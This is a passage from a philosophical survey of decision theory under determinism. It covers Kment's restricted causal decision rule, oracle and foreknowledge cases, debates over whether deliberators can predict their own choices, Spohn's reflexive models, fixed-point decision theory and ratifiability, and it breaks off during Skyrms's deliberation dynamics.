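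Some philosophers, including Cian Dorr, avoid miracles by letting the past vary. On their view, if she had acted differently, the laws would still have held and the universe would have been slightly different at every earlier time. CDT then gives the intuitive answer to both bets. However, Kment constructs a third bet with the same payoffs as the first but a different P. The new P is the proposition that yesterday's *actual* state, combined with whatever laws hold, makes her keep her arm down. If the laws would have been the same whatever she did, this P would have had the same truth value too, and CDT again recommends raising her arm.

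Schwarz, in *Decision-making under determinism*, explains why the problem keeps returning. An agent has no causal control over the past or the laws of nature, so it seems she should hold both fixed. But if the laws are deterministic, the two together imply what she will do, so she cannot hold both fixed while varying the act.

### Only the states in which the act is possible

Kment thinks causal beliefs matter in CDT because an agent uses them to identify the facts her decision does not affect. She should stay certain of those facts while she imagines each act. People often summarise CDT as advice to choose the act with the best effects, but Kment thinks this misidentifies the role of causation. Suppose that the world will improve if either the agent or Mary presses a button, and the agent is certain that Mary will press hers later this evening. If the agent presses first, her act will cause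 the improvement, but she has no reason to press if all she wants is a better world.

These unaffected facts include the laws, the past, and future events that don't depend on her decision, such as Mary's pressing the button. The agent does not know all of them, so she has to average over the possibilities. For an act A, the calculation runs as follows:

1. List the possible *background states*, each of which is a complete description of everything the decision does not affect.
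2. Discard the states in which A is impossible.
3. Divide the remaining credences by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Multiply the value of A's result in each remaining state by the new credence in that state, and add up the products.

Step 2 is the main departure from CDT. Kment argues that an agent should try to value an act as she would if she knew all the unaffected facts. If those facts ruled the act out, her better-informed self would have no value to give it, so she should estimate the value assuming there is one. The account is neutral about whether an agent is free only if more than one act is possible.

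If she is certain that the unaffected facts do not determine her act, step 2 discards nothing and she gets the same values as under CDT. If she is certain that they do determine it, the states that remain for A are exactly those in which she does A, so she gets the same values as under EDT. If she is unsure, the value of A is a mixture:

Value of A = w × (value under EDT if the facts determine her act) + (1 − w) × (value under CDT if they do not)

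Here w is her credence that the unaffected facts determine her act, given that A is possible.

Suppose that in the first bet her credence that the facts determine her act is 0.85 instead of 1. Suppose also that she thinks the facts are as likely to determine one act as the other, and that she is equally likely to do either if they determine neither.

| Background state | Credence | Raise the arm | Keep it down |
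|---|---|---|---|
| Makes her raise it | 0.425 | −$1 | Impossible |
| Makes her keep it down | 0.425 | Impossible | $1 |
| Leaves both acts possible | 0.15 | −$1 | −$10 |

Raising her arm loses $1 in every state that allows it. Keeping it down is possible in states with a total credence of 0.575, so w is 0.425 / 0.575, or about 0.74. The expected value of keeping it down is 0.74 × $1 − 0.26 × $10, or about −$1.87 when w is not rounded. She should therefore raise her arm. On this account, she should keep it down only if her credence that the facts determine her act is above 0.9.

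At 0.85, EDT still recommends keeping her arm down, with a value of −$0.65. EDT and Kment's rule give the third state different weights. In that state, she keeps her arm down only half the time, so keeping it down is evidence against the state, and EDT halves its weight. Kment's rule ignores this evidence, as CDT would, because the state allows both acts.

The rule usually gives the right answer to the bet on the laws as well. If her credence in L is the same whichever answer she assumes to be possible, the rule recommends affirming L whenever she thinks it more likely than not. But Kment describes a variant in which these credences differ. She has a credence of 0.6 that L is true and, together with the past, determines that she denies it, and a credence of 0.1 that L is true and, together with the past, determines that she affirms it. The remaining 0.3 is her credence that L is false and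 both answers are possible. Her credence that affirming is possible is therefore 0.4, and on that assumption affirming has a 25% chance of being right. Her credence that denying is possible is 0.9, and on that assumption denying has about a 33% chance of being right. The rule therefore recommends denying L, although she is 70% confident that it is true.

Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it is hard to accept. The agent's answer is not evidence about L, so if her credences are accurate, 70% of people in her position who deny L are wrong, and 70% of those who affirm it are right.

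### The effect on Newcomb's problem

Under Kment's rule, an agent facing Newcomb's problem should take one box if she is certain that the unaffected facts determine her choice, and both boxes if she is certain that they do not. This holds even if the predictor is equally reliable in both cases. If she is unsure, what she should do depends on her credences.

Even a small credence that the facts determine the agent's choice can be enough to change the recommendation. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, so her credence that the million is there is 0.5. If her credence that the facts determine her choice is 0.1, then w is about 0.05. Taking one box has an expected value of about $526,000, and taking both has an expected value of about $475,000. She should take both only if her credence that the facts determine her choice is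 below about 0.2%. Two-boxers who find determinism even slightly plausible would therefore have to switch to one box, much as they would under the averaging rule that Stern rejected.

The values also jump. If she is certain that the facts make one of the choices 99.99% likely without guaranteeing it, one box is worth $500,000 and two boxes are worth $501,000. If she is certain that they guarantee it, one box is worth $990,000 and two boxes are worth $11,000. Kment replies that she should evaluate each choice on the assumption that it is possible, and that her credence in the million given this assumption jumps in the same way. This explains the jump, but the jump is still strange, because her answer should depend on whether the facts made her choice certain or merely 99.99% likely, and no experiment could show her which.

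Kment also has to give up the unrestricted dominance principle, which is the main argument for taking both boxes. Under that principle, the agent should raise her arm in the first bet, because raising it pays more whether P is true or false. Kment instead proposes that an act which is better in every state is the better choice only if the states do not depend on the choice and the agent's credence in each state stays the same whichever act she assumes to be possible. The first bet fails the second condition, because P is certainly false if raising her arm is possible.

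A causal decision theorist may find that consequence unacceptable. Elga (2022), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, asks whether someone who cares only about speaking the truth must affirm a deterministic theory she is confident is true, and whether an agent must take both boxes whenever doing so causally dominates taking one. Causal decision theorists are under pressure to answer yes to both questions, but many existing decision theories are inconsistent with those answers. On Kment's account, an agent need not always take both boxes when doing so causally dominates taking one.

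### Three attempts to keep CDT

The philosopher James Joyce defended CDT in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. In the version Kment discusses, the agent is highly confident, but not certain, that a deterministic principle is a law. Joyce argues that if the principle is a law, she faces no real choice, so she should consider only what would be best if it is not. He concludes that she should raise her arm.

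Kment replies that the past might determine an agent's act *by* determining that she makes a genuine decision. A further bet, on whether determinism is true, illustrates a problem with Joyce's reasoning. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. Someone who is almost certain of determinism should surely bet on it. But if she sets aside every case in which her act is determined, she will bet on indeterminism to gain a dollar. Joyce could insist that the bet does not matter if determinism is true, because the bettor could not have bet otherwise. But someone who expects to lose a million dollars by making a bet has an excellent reason not to make it.

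Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep CDT's counterfactuals but treat some of them as irrelevant to deliberation. If the agent is certain that getting a result from an act would break the actual laws, she should ignore that result when evaluating the act. In the first bet, she is certain that raising her arm and winning would break the laws, so only the $1 loss counts if she raises it. Likewise, only the $1 gain counts if she keeps her arm down.

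This works because each act has one impossible result. Kment adds a coin to make both results possible. Yesterday someone tossed a coin that had a 60% chance of landing tails, and the agent does not know how it landed. Raising her arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Either act could win or lose without breaking any law, so neither result counts as irrelevant. CDT then gives raising a 0.4 + 0.6Cr(P) chance of winning and keeping down a 0.6Cr(P) chance, so it recommends raising. But P is false whenever she raises her arm and true whenever she keeps it down, so raising wins only if the coin landed heads (probability 0.4), and keeping it down wins only if it landed tails (probability 0.6). The agent should therefore ignore impossible combinations of act and state, and not only impossible results.

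Williamson and Sandgren's proposal does not solve the bet on the laws, which they treat as a separate challenge in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*. Kment reports that they suggest either allowing counterfactuals about impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws stay the same although the act is different, or denying that the bet is a genuine decision. The second suggestion is close to Joyce's position and is no easier to accept here, because people do decide whether to affirm a theory.

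In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow changes the counterfactuals themselves. Suppose someone is certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever occurs. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. She should obviously take *a*. But if choosing differently would have required a miracle, *b* seems better by a dollar whichever bet she takes. If she takes *a*, she wins $10 but would have won $11 with *b*. If she takes *b*, she wins $1 but would have won nothing with *a*. A similar bet on the initial conditions of the universe raises the same problem for views on which the past would have been different if she had chosen differently.

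Gallow wants it to be true that if the decision-maker had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle, and also true that if she had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been the same. He evaluates each claim in a separate small causal model. The variables in a model must be able to take any combination of values. Her choice and the occurrence of a miracle can do so, and her choice does not influence whether a miracle occurs, so the first model holds the absence of a miracle fixed when her choice changes. The second model does the same for the initial conditions. No model can contain all three variables, because the actual initial conditions without a miracle allow only one choice. We therefore cannot infer that *both* facts would have stayed the same. With each claim evaluated in its own model, CDT recommends *a* in each bet.

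The gap shows if she bets on the conjunction, that there is no miracle and the initial conditions are as she believes. Gallow's theory does not determine what would have happened if she had chosen differently, so CDT gives no definite advice. He thinks this is acceptable because it is unclear whether the conjunction is outside her control, even if each part is. He compares a coin that she could have flipped but didn't. She cannot make it land heads and she cannot make it land tails, but she can control whether it lands on neither side, by deciding whether to flip it. (Kment's rule does not help with this bet either. If she is certain of both the laws and the initial conditions, only one act is possible in any state she takes seriously, and the other act has no value.)

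In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023), Schwarz objects that a single deal can combine the bet on the laws with the bet on the past. If the agent should accept each bet separately, it is odd that the theory leaves open whether she should accept them together. Gallow answered in the comments that it can be reasonable to bet that a coin will not land heads, and to bet that it will not land tails, but not to bet that it will do neither. This answer seems incomplete, because a bet that the coin will do neither pays differently from the two separate bets taken together, whereas Schwarz meant the combined deal to be equivalent to the separate ones.

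Schwarz also tries to get around the restriction on models by describing the laws more weakly. Suppose the laws contain a parameter that could be 0 or 1, and a variable records only whether laws of that general form hold. Her act, this variable and the initial conditions can then take any combination of values, so they can all appear in one model. But the model seems to imply that if she had bet that some terrible past event never happened, it never would have happened. Gallow accepted that a simplification in the paper had caused this problem, and proposed restoring a stricter requirement from his earlier work, that a model also be correct in the worlds reached by changing its variables. Schwarz found this strange too, since such worlds may have a different causal structure from ours.

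Of the three replies, Gallow's stays closest to how people ordinarily think about a single bet on the laws or the past. But it avoids the contradiction by always treating the laws and the past separately, even though under determinism the two together settle the act. Kment's rule treats them together, so it can handle the coin case.

### When the known fact lies in the future

Fixed facts can also concern the future. Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, imagines an oracle who learns of future events much as other people remember past ones, because the events cause her knowledge. An agent can pay $50 for a ticket that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. The oracle tells the agent it will land tails. If the agent uses the coin's objective chance of 50%, buying the ticket has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, so CDT seems to recommend buying a ticket the agent knows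 will lose.

Gallow argues that she should hold the result of the toss fixed, although it is in the future and depends on chance, because buying the ticket does not affect it. CDT then puts the value of buying at −$50. Kment's list of unaffected facts gives the same result.

But her choice may affect the fact that the oracle reveals. Suppose a pauper must go into battle and has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it. The armour would cost him his life savings. The oracle says that he will survive, so he is tempted to keep his money. Gallow points out that the pauper knows he will survive, but not that he will survive *whatever he does*. If he buys the armour, it will probably be the reason he survives. Suppose his life is worth 100 and his savings are worth 10, and let q be his credence that he will buy the armour. Under CDT, buying is worth 90 + 10q and not buying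 is worth 110 − 90q, so he should buy whenever q is above 0.2. Gallow thinks the pauper should buy the armour whatever q is.

Stern would hold such foreknowledge fixed. In his example, smoking causes lung cancer by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells a woman that her lungs will blacken. Stern thinks she may as well enjoy the cigarettes. Gallow replies that if hardly anything except smoking blackens lungs, deciding not to smoke should make her doubt the prophecy. He also shows that Stern's rule fails when the foreknowledge concerns the choice itself. If an oracle says a person will take $100 instead of $1, she can evaluate taking the $1 only by supposing that she takes it while holding fixed that she doesn't.

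This is the same clash as in Ahmed's first bet, but here the agent can let the supposedly fixed fact vary, because a true prophecy about her choice depends on that choice. In Ahmed's bet, yesterday's state does not depend on whether she raises her arm. Gallow thinks she should take the $100 even if the oracle says that she will take the $1. As she comes to favour the $100, she should become more confident that the oracle was wrong or that she has misremembered the prophecy.

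## An agent offered a bet on her own choice: whether a deliberator can predict her act

Someone who hears an oracle's forecast of her choice can doubt it, but philosophers disagree about whether she can forecast the choice herself while she is still deciding. The answer matters for evidential prediction because the usual definition of Cr(B | A) divides by her credence in her own act A, which leaves Cr(B | A) undefined if she has no such credence.

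Suppose a woman is deciding whether to go to a concert or stay at home. Going is worth $10 to her and staying is worth $7. A bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays out if she does one of these things. Normally the most a person will pay for such a ticket shows how confident she is. For example, someone who would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains has a credence of 0.7 in rain. But these are the most she should pay for a ticket on her own choice, if the bookmaker offers only that one:

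| Payout | Ticket on going | Ticket on staying |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $0 |
| $100 | $100 | $97 |

With a $1 ticket on going, she goes, as she would have done anyway, and collects the dollar. A $1 ticket on staying is worthless to her, because to win it she would have to give up an evening that she values $3 more. With a $100 ticket on staying, she stays at home and ends up with $107 minus the price, which is better than the $10 from going if the ticket costs less than $97. At the higher stake, the most she would pay for each ticket corresponds to a credence of 1 in going and 0.97 in staying, though she can do only one. These prices depend on what she wants and what she controls, and they need not measure any belief about what she will do.

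Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the problem to Frank Ramsey's 1926 definition of credence in terms of the gambles a person is disposed to accept. If a second gamble pays according to whether she accepts a first one, it adds a fixed reward to accepting the first. Her supposed credence that she will accept the first plays no part in calculating whether to do so. On Ramsey's definition, she therefore has no credence in an act while she is choosing it. She can have one about a later act, such as whether she will keep a resolution, but Ramsey thought this required her to dissociate herself from her future self.

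### From betting odds to a single option

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses the bet to argue that a deliberator should have no credences in her present options. Applied to the concert, the argument runs as follows:

1. The woman prefers going, and she can combine either act with buying or refusing the ticket. She should therefore pay up to the full payout for a ticket on going.
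2. If that price measures her credence, she is certain that she will go.
3. A deliberator must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. If she is certain that she will go, staying at home is not one of her options.
4. The acts she may rationally choose are then the only acts open to her, so a theory of rational choice never rules anything out.

Levi avoids this result by denying that she has a credence in either act. The argument depends on step 2. Levi grants that someone could consistently have credences in her options if they did not set her betting odds, but he considers such credences useless for deliberation. Wolfgang Spohn defended a similar principle in 1977, arguing that a model of a decision should contain only what is relevant to making it.

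Wlodek Rabinowicz objects that her willingness to buy the ticket *and* go does not show that she would buy the ticket considered by itself. If she has any doubt about going, paying a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if she goes risks a loss with no chance of a gain. Levi replies that she can simply choose to go with the ticket in her pocket. If she doubts that she would go through with it, she may bet on her behaviour as she would bet on the weather, but then she isn't deliberating about it.

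That reply explains why the ticket can't measure her credence, but it doesn't show that she had none before the bookmaker arrived. In a passage that Liu and Price quote, Rabinowicz says that when the offer of a bet would influence the probability of an event, betting rates stop tracking probabilities, but the event may still have one. Similarly, a warm thermometer gives a false reading for a single drop of water, but the drop had a temperature before it was measured. Step 2 also assumes that she has finished comparing the two evenings and is sure to act on the result. Someone halfway through the comparison could be 70% confident of going without having ruled out staying.

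### Reasons to keep the credence

Joyce also thinks that credences in one's own acts are difficult to measure but not incoherent. As Liu and Price report, Joyce agrees with Levi that "I am likely to go, so I should go" is a fallacy. A theory can avoid this fallacy just by leaving the credence in an act out of the calculation of any act's expected utility. But Joyce thinks the agent needs the credence to understand how her behaviour comes about. The woman believes that she will go if she decides to go and stay if she decides to stay, so any credence about her decision gives her a credence about her act.

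In Joyce's model, the woman's confidence that she will decide to go to the concert rises as going looks better to her, and she has normally made up her mind when she is certain. This confidence is self-fulfilling, so she always has enough evidence for it. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, treats these changing choice probabilities as predictions until deliberation settles, and after that as the strength of her motives. Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, objects that accounts of this kind rely on a basic ability to believe at will. Joyce can answer that the woman's confidence depends on the merits of the concert, and that she can't raise it on a whim. But then her view of the concert changes her mind, and the self-fulfilling belief seems to add little.

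Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives a more practical reason to keep these credences: other credences depend on them. In one of his examples, a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence that he will go to Iraq, he can have none that she will worry. The same is true of everything else that depends on his choice, which would make it hard to plan. The concert-goer may have to reserve a taxi before she decides whether to go, and it would help her to know how likely she is to need it. Levi could treat "reserve a taxi and go" as another combined option, but then she would have to decide on the whole evening at once.

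Hájek also imagines someone who knows a great deal about an unidentified agent's situation, forms credences about what the agent will choose, and then discovers that she is that agent. It would be odd if her credences vanished at that moment, especially since she can now add what she knows from introspection.

### Knowing by deciding

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are ordinary. A satellite navigator has no current route while it recalculates. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, learned something relevant over lunch, and is now thinking it through. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, and she has not yet arrived at a new one. Deliberation could suspend a person's credences about her act in the same way, especially if she can't weigh her options while studying her own habits.

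Liu and Price also offer a deeper explanation, from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather rather than your state of mind. Moran calls this *transparency* and extends it to action. When the woman asks herself what she is going to do tonight, she considers what is good about the concert rather than how often she has gone out before. Liu and Price imagine a guest whose landlady asks whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. While he is still deciding, the second question only repeats the first.

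On this account, much of the dispute is about words. A phone that tracks the woman's habits could assign a probability of 0.7 to her going, and if we count her and the phone as one agent, that agent has a credence in its act. Joyce and Levi agree that a deliberator may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, a principle Joyce calls *evidential autonomy*. Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief, but Ramsey and Levi do not.

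Liu and Price are probably right about how people usually come to know what they will do. But if someone offered Miss Marple a bet in the garden, she could surely name some odds. A man deciding whether to start a diet can consider its merits and also remember that he gave up the last six, and he would be unwise to ignore that when he plans his shopping. Transparency gives him a reason not to treat his record as the answer to his question, but he can still consult it. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova introduces the thesis as a claim about which evidence a deliberator can rationally take into account, and in that form it allows him to have a credence about what he will do.

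Still, a forecast of one's own act is less stable than a forecast of someone else's. Jenann Ismael, whose work Liu and Price compare with Joyce's, calls choices "wild cards" because making a choice creates the evidence for it and can overturn whatever the agent believed about it before. If the woman infers from her habits that she will probably go, she can respond to that prediction, perhaps by staying at home because she dislikes being predictable.

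*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the extreme case of an agent who can always predict her act and can always rebel against the prediction. No agent can have both abilities, and the essay compares this with the *halting problem*. No program can correctly predict, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, because one could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. But this rules out only perfect prediction. An agent who sometimes rebels can still be 70% confident of what she will do.

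### Ramsey's thesis about the past

Even if Levi is right, evidential prediction can still work. Ramsey held that a person can have a credence in q given p without any definite credence in p. Several later philosophers, including Price and Hájek, have also treated conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. The woman can be 90% confident of meeting a friend given that she goes, with no view about whether she will go. Levi accepts decision theories that use only such conditional probabilities, but he rejects Jeffrey's version of EDT because it assigns a probability to every proposition, including those about the agent's present acts.

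CDT has more trouble with Levi's thesis than one might expect, because it uses unconditional credences in states. In the smoking case, a woman who does not know whether she has the urge has a credence of 0.74 in the gene if she smokes, 0.26 if she abstains, and 0.5 overall. The overall figure must be an average of the other two, so if q is her credence that she will smoke:

0.5 = 0.74q + 0.26(1 − q)

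This makes q equal to 0.5, so anyone who has the other three credences is committed to a credence in her own act. Levi reasons similarly about Newcomb's problem. He concludes that it isn't a proper decision problem and that his thesis undermines both EDT and CDT wherever they conflict. This is hard to accept, because a smoker who has read these statistics still has to decide whether to smoke. It is more plausible that she has a credence in smoking than that she faces no proper decision.

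Ramsey held another thesis that would remove the difficulty. In *General Propositions and Causality* (1929), he claimed that a person's choice gives her no evidence about the past while she is making it. Other people can treat it as a sign of what happened earlier, and so can she once she has made it. Price similarly says that, from the agent's point of view, free acts are probabilistically independent of everything except their effects. If the thesis is true, Cr(s | A) equals Cr(s) for every past state s. Evidential and interventionist predictions then coincide, and EDT recommends smoking and taking both boxes. The equation above also no longer determines q, because all three credences in the gene are the same.

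But Ramsey's thesis does not follow from the absence of a credence in the act. The smoker could decline to say how likely she is to smoke and still think the gene more likely if she smokes than if she abstains. Following the thesis can also cost a deliberator money. Suppose a friend who predicts the concert-goer correctly 90% of the time wrote down yesterday whether she would go, and that she now has a credence of 0.5 in each forecast whichever act she supposes. She should be willing to sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the friend wrote "go", with the sale cancelled if she stays at home. Once she has gone, her choice is evidence of what the friend wrote, so she should value the ticket at 90 cents and be willing to buy it back for that much. If she also sells the corresponding ticket on "stay", cancelled if she goes, she loses 40 cents whatever she does, and she can foresee the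 loss.

If the friend's record doesn't apply to a free choice, as a defender of the thesis might say, then her choice, once made, should be no sign of the forecast either, but Ramsey allowed that it could be. Fernandes's account of proper deliberation supports a version of the thesis limited to deliberators who have access to the states that connect their decisions with the past.

### Spohn's reflexive models

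Spohn was a committed two-boxer for decades, on an account close to Glymour and Meek's. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, he keeps the principle that a choice should not depend on the probability of making it, but adds the agent's own decision to the causal graph. The act has no causes in an ordinary *decision graph*, but a *reflexive* decision graph adds a node for the beliefs, desires and intention that produce it.

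Spohn introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*. A scientist offers a woman $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and the reward depends only on the scan. By noon, drinking can only make her ill, so she seems to have no reason to drink. Since she knows this in advance, it is hard to see how she could form the intention.

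Spohn replies that she can decide before midnight and refuse to reconsider. Her decision then causes both the result of the scan and the drinking. She can work out what to decide as follows:

1. Draw the reflexive graph, with arrows from the decision to the act and to the scan.
2. Remove the decision, and draw an arrow from the act to every other effect of the decision, even if that effect comes earlier than the act.
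3. Cut any arrows that lead into the act.
4. Choose the act with the highest expected utility in the graph that remains.

The new arrow runs from drinking at noon to a scan at midnight. It means that both come from the decision she is making, not that drinking influences the scan. In this graph, drinking brings $10,000 and a few hours of illness, and not drinking brings neither, so she should decide to drink and then do it.

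Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Eells had assumed that some hidden factor causes both the prediction and the agent's decision, which is why the metatickle defence recommends taking both boxes. In Spohn's graph, the decision causes both the prediction and the act. Deciding to take one box helps to put the million there, so a follower of CDT should decide to take one box. Spohn compares this with a variant of the smoking case in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. In that case, a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

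These models also allow a compromise on self-prediction. In the full reflexive graph, the agent has credences in all her acts, and she can predict later ones from the decisions she expects to face. She chooses using the reduced graph, which omits her credence in the present act. She can therefore have the credence that Joyce wants her to have without using it to choose.

The case for one-boxing depends on when she decides. Someone who first hears about the boxes when standing in front of them seems to decide too late to affect the prediction. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one box all along and only discover this by deliberating, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of the account, and it does seem weak. If she was committed before the prediction, today's deliberation only reveals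 that the million is there. If she is still uncommitted today, the predictor must have detected something else, and Eells's graph fits better. Spohn has shown that CDT favours deciding early to take one box, which agrees with its advice to sign Everitt and colleagues' contract before the prediction, but this doesn't help someone who is still undecided in front of the boxes.

### Certainty about an act one never performs

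Too much confidence about one's own act can do more harm than having no credence in it. Suppose the concert-goer assumes the concert will be dreadful and is certain she will stay at home. Her credence in any result given that she goes is undefined. If she compares only acts that have a value, staying at home is the only option left, so she stays and her certainty turns out to be correct. Treating conditional credence as basic would let her assign a value to going, but that value could be far too low, and she would never go and find out.

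A reasoner that relies on proofs can fall into a similar trap. Suppose a program must take either a $5 note or a $10 note and has access to its own code. For each note, it searches for a proof of what it gets if it takes that note, and it acts on the first complete comparison it finds. Let S be the statement "If the program takes the $5 note, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 note, it gets nothing".

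1. Suppose the program finds a proof of S. It takes the $5 note, because $5 is more than nothing.
2. It therefore does not take the $10 note. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of S is true. The first half is true in any case.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The program can prove this from its own code.
4. According to *Löb's theorem*, a formal system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S. The program therefore proves S and takes the $5 note.

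The argument assumes that the search finds this proof before any rival proof. S is then true, but it is badly misleading about what taking the $10 note would bring. One remedy is a rule that the program takes any note it proves it will not take. If its reasoning is consistent, it can never find such a proof, so it cannot use step 2 to dismiss the larger note. The rule keeps every option a serious possibility, as Levi's third step does, but it applies to proofs rather than beliefs.

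In a passage that Liu and Price quote, Ramsey had already distinguished two readings of "if". He says that "If I do p, q will result" can mean "Either not-p or q", but that when a result is only probable, the relevant belief is a credence in q *given* p. Someone who is almost certain that she will stay at home must be almost certain that *either* she will not go out *or* she will win the lottery, but she can still think it very unlikely that she would win the lottery given that she went out.

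### Choosing a belief that makes itself true

*On decision-prediction fixed points* argues that for an agent that models itself well enough, predicting an act amounts to deciding on it. Several predictions might each come true if the agent made them, so the agent should choose the most useful one. A commenter objects that a person can know exactly what she will do and still wish she would do something else. The objection seems right for anyone whose predictions don't control her behaviour, so the idea can apply only where predicting an act brings it about.

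Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, describes a decision theory of this kind, *fixed-point decision theory*. The agent begins with a function instead of a single set of credences. For each set of credences she might adopt, the function gives the probabilities that would hold if she adopted it. A *fixed point* is a set of credences that the function returns unchanged, so adopting it makes it accurate. The agent should adopt the fixed point with the highest expected utility.

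In an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, a man is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Every degree of confidence is a fixed point, so on this theory he should be certain of success. Ordinary acts can work the same way. Suppose a robot's motor starts if the robot's credence that it will start is above 3/4, and otherwise stays off. The robot can then start the motor by becoming certain that it will start. A rebellious agent, who goes out if her credence in going is below 0.5 and otherwise stays at home, has no fixed point. Demski excludes such agents by requiring that small changes in credence never make the result jump.

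The main difficulty is learning which acts the agent controls. Suppose the concert-goer's chance of going always equals the probability she assigns to going, so every credence is a fixed point. She gives this hypothesis a weight of one half, and gives the other half to a false hypothesis on which her chance of going is only half her credence. Combining the two multiplies her credence by 0.75, so a credence of 0.4 becomes 0.3, and only a credence of 0 stays unchanged. She therefore becomes certain that she will stay at home, and she stays. Both hypotheses imply this, so staying home gives her no reason to prefer the true one, and she could spend years at home without learning that she was able to go.

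An agent can learn about a fixed point if credences near it tend to move towards it, because hypotheses that favour it then make successful predictions. If nearby credences tend to move away, she generally cannot learn about it, even if it would be the best fixed point for her. Demski considers biasing credences towards good outcomes, as a news network might by understating the risk of bank runs to prevent them. But the forecasts would then be inaccurate, and viewers who noticed the bias could correct for it. The concert-goer could also experiment by going out occasionally, but while she keeps to her only fixed point, she gives going out no chance.

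## Agents who learn from their own leanings: Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

If a deliberator can have a credence about what she will choose, as Joyce holds and Levi denies, that credence can tell her something about the world. Suppose a woman facing Newcomb's boxes notices that she is leaning towards taking one box. The predictor may have detected the same tendency yesterday, so she should become more confident that the million is there. That may change how the two choices compare, which may change her leaning again. Her deliberation runs in a loop:

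1. Her leaning gives her a choice probability for each act, which is her credence that she will end up choosing it.
2. The choice probabilities change her credence about the state of the world, because her acts and the state are correlated.
3. The new credence changes the expected utility of the acts.
4. The difference in expected utility changes her leaning, and the loop begins again.

She gets no outside evidence, so she learns only from her own deliberation. She reaches an *equilibrium* when another round of deliberation would change nothing.

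### A choice that still looks best once made

Under Richard Jeffrey's ratificationism, which led to good advice for the smoker, the agent looks ahead to the end of this process. An act that passes the theory's test is *ratifiable*. Sobel quotes Jeffrey's romantic version of the rule: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

*Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) defines ratifiability precisely. To test an act, the agent values every act using her credences in the states given the act being tested. That act is ratifiable if it does at least as well as the others. As in EDT, the credences depend on the act she is testing, but as in CDT, they stay the same while she compares it with the other acts. She also needs to know which facts her acts cannot influence, so the test relies on causal judgment.

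With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the test gives these values:

| Choice she supposes she has made | Credence in the million | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes is the only option that passes the test. If she supposes that she has decided to take just one box, she is nearly sure that it contains the million, but taking the other box as well would gain her another $1,000.

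Jeffrey came to think the test sometimes fails because of van Fraassen's example of two prisoners, whose slips in carrying out their decisions go in the same direction. Sobel finds the example implausible because whatever might stop a prisoner from carrying out a decision, such as a stroke, would hardly happen to both at once. He prefers the example of the cinema-goer who is nearly sure the popcorn has sold out. In Sobel's version of the test, the cinema-goer supposes he has made a decision, then asks what each act would indicate. If he supposes he has decided to go to the lobby, he becomes nearly sure there is popcorn, and going looks best. If he supposes he has decided to stay but goes anyway, the hidden message probably overrode his decision, so again there is probably popcorn. Going therefore passes the test and staying fails, even though he is nearly sure the popcorn has sold out.

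Both acts pass under Skyrms's definition, because each looks best given the state it indicates. The test no longer rules out the sensible act, but it does not select that act over the other.

Skyrms also proves that an agent with modest self-knowledge must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. Suppose she expects to learn something before she chooses, perhaps only by thinking. She knows that she will then choose an act with the highest causal expected utility, and she knows how she would break a tie. She will therefore choose a given act only after learning something that makes it best. If the act is best given each of several pieces of information, it is also best given only that one of them is true. Supposing that she will choose the act tells her only that one of the pieces of information that would lead her to choose it is true, so the act is best on that supposition.

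In Newcomb's problem, this agent must be certain from the start that she will take both boxes. If she also thinks the predictor is infallible, she must be certain that the opaque box is empty. EDT then cannot recommend taking one box, because she gives that act zero credence, which leaves its evidential value undefined.

### An evidential deliberator who stalls

An agent who follows EDT throughout her deliberation may never become certain of taking both boxes. Huttegger presents an earlier model by Skyrms in which the agent's choice probabilities change according to a *law of motion*. The probability that she will take both boxes rises while that act has the higher expected utility, falls while it has the lower one, and stays the same while the two acts have equal expected utility. This rule makes sense if she treats the acts' current expected utilities as her best estimates of their final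 ones.

Let p₁ be her credence that the million is there given that she takes one box, and p₂ her credence that it is there given that she takes both. If utility is linear in money, the evidential values are:

One box: 1,000,000 × p₁

Both boxes: 1,000,000 × p₂ + 1,000

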